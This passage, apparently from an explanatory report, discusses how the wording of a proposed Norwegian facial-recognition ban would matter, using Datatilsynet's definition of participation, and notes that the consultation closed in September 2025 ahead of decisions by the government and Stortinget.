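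The effect of a ban would also depend on its wording. Under Datatilsynet's definition, a passenger who chooses to show her face to a camera at an airport gate participates, so a ban need not affect her. A football supporter does not participate in the same sense if a camera compares his face with a list as he walks through the only entrance, even if he has read a sign about it. The consultation closed on 30 September 2025. The government would then decide whether to include a ban in its bill, and Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, would decide whether to adopt one.
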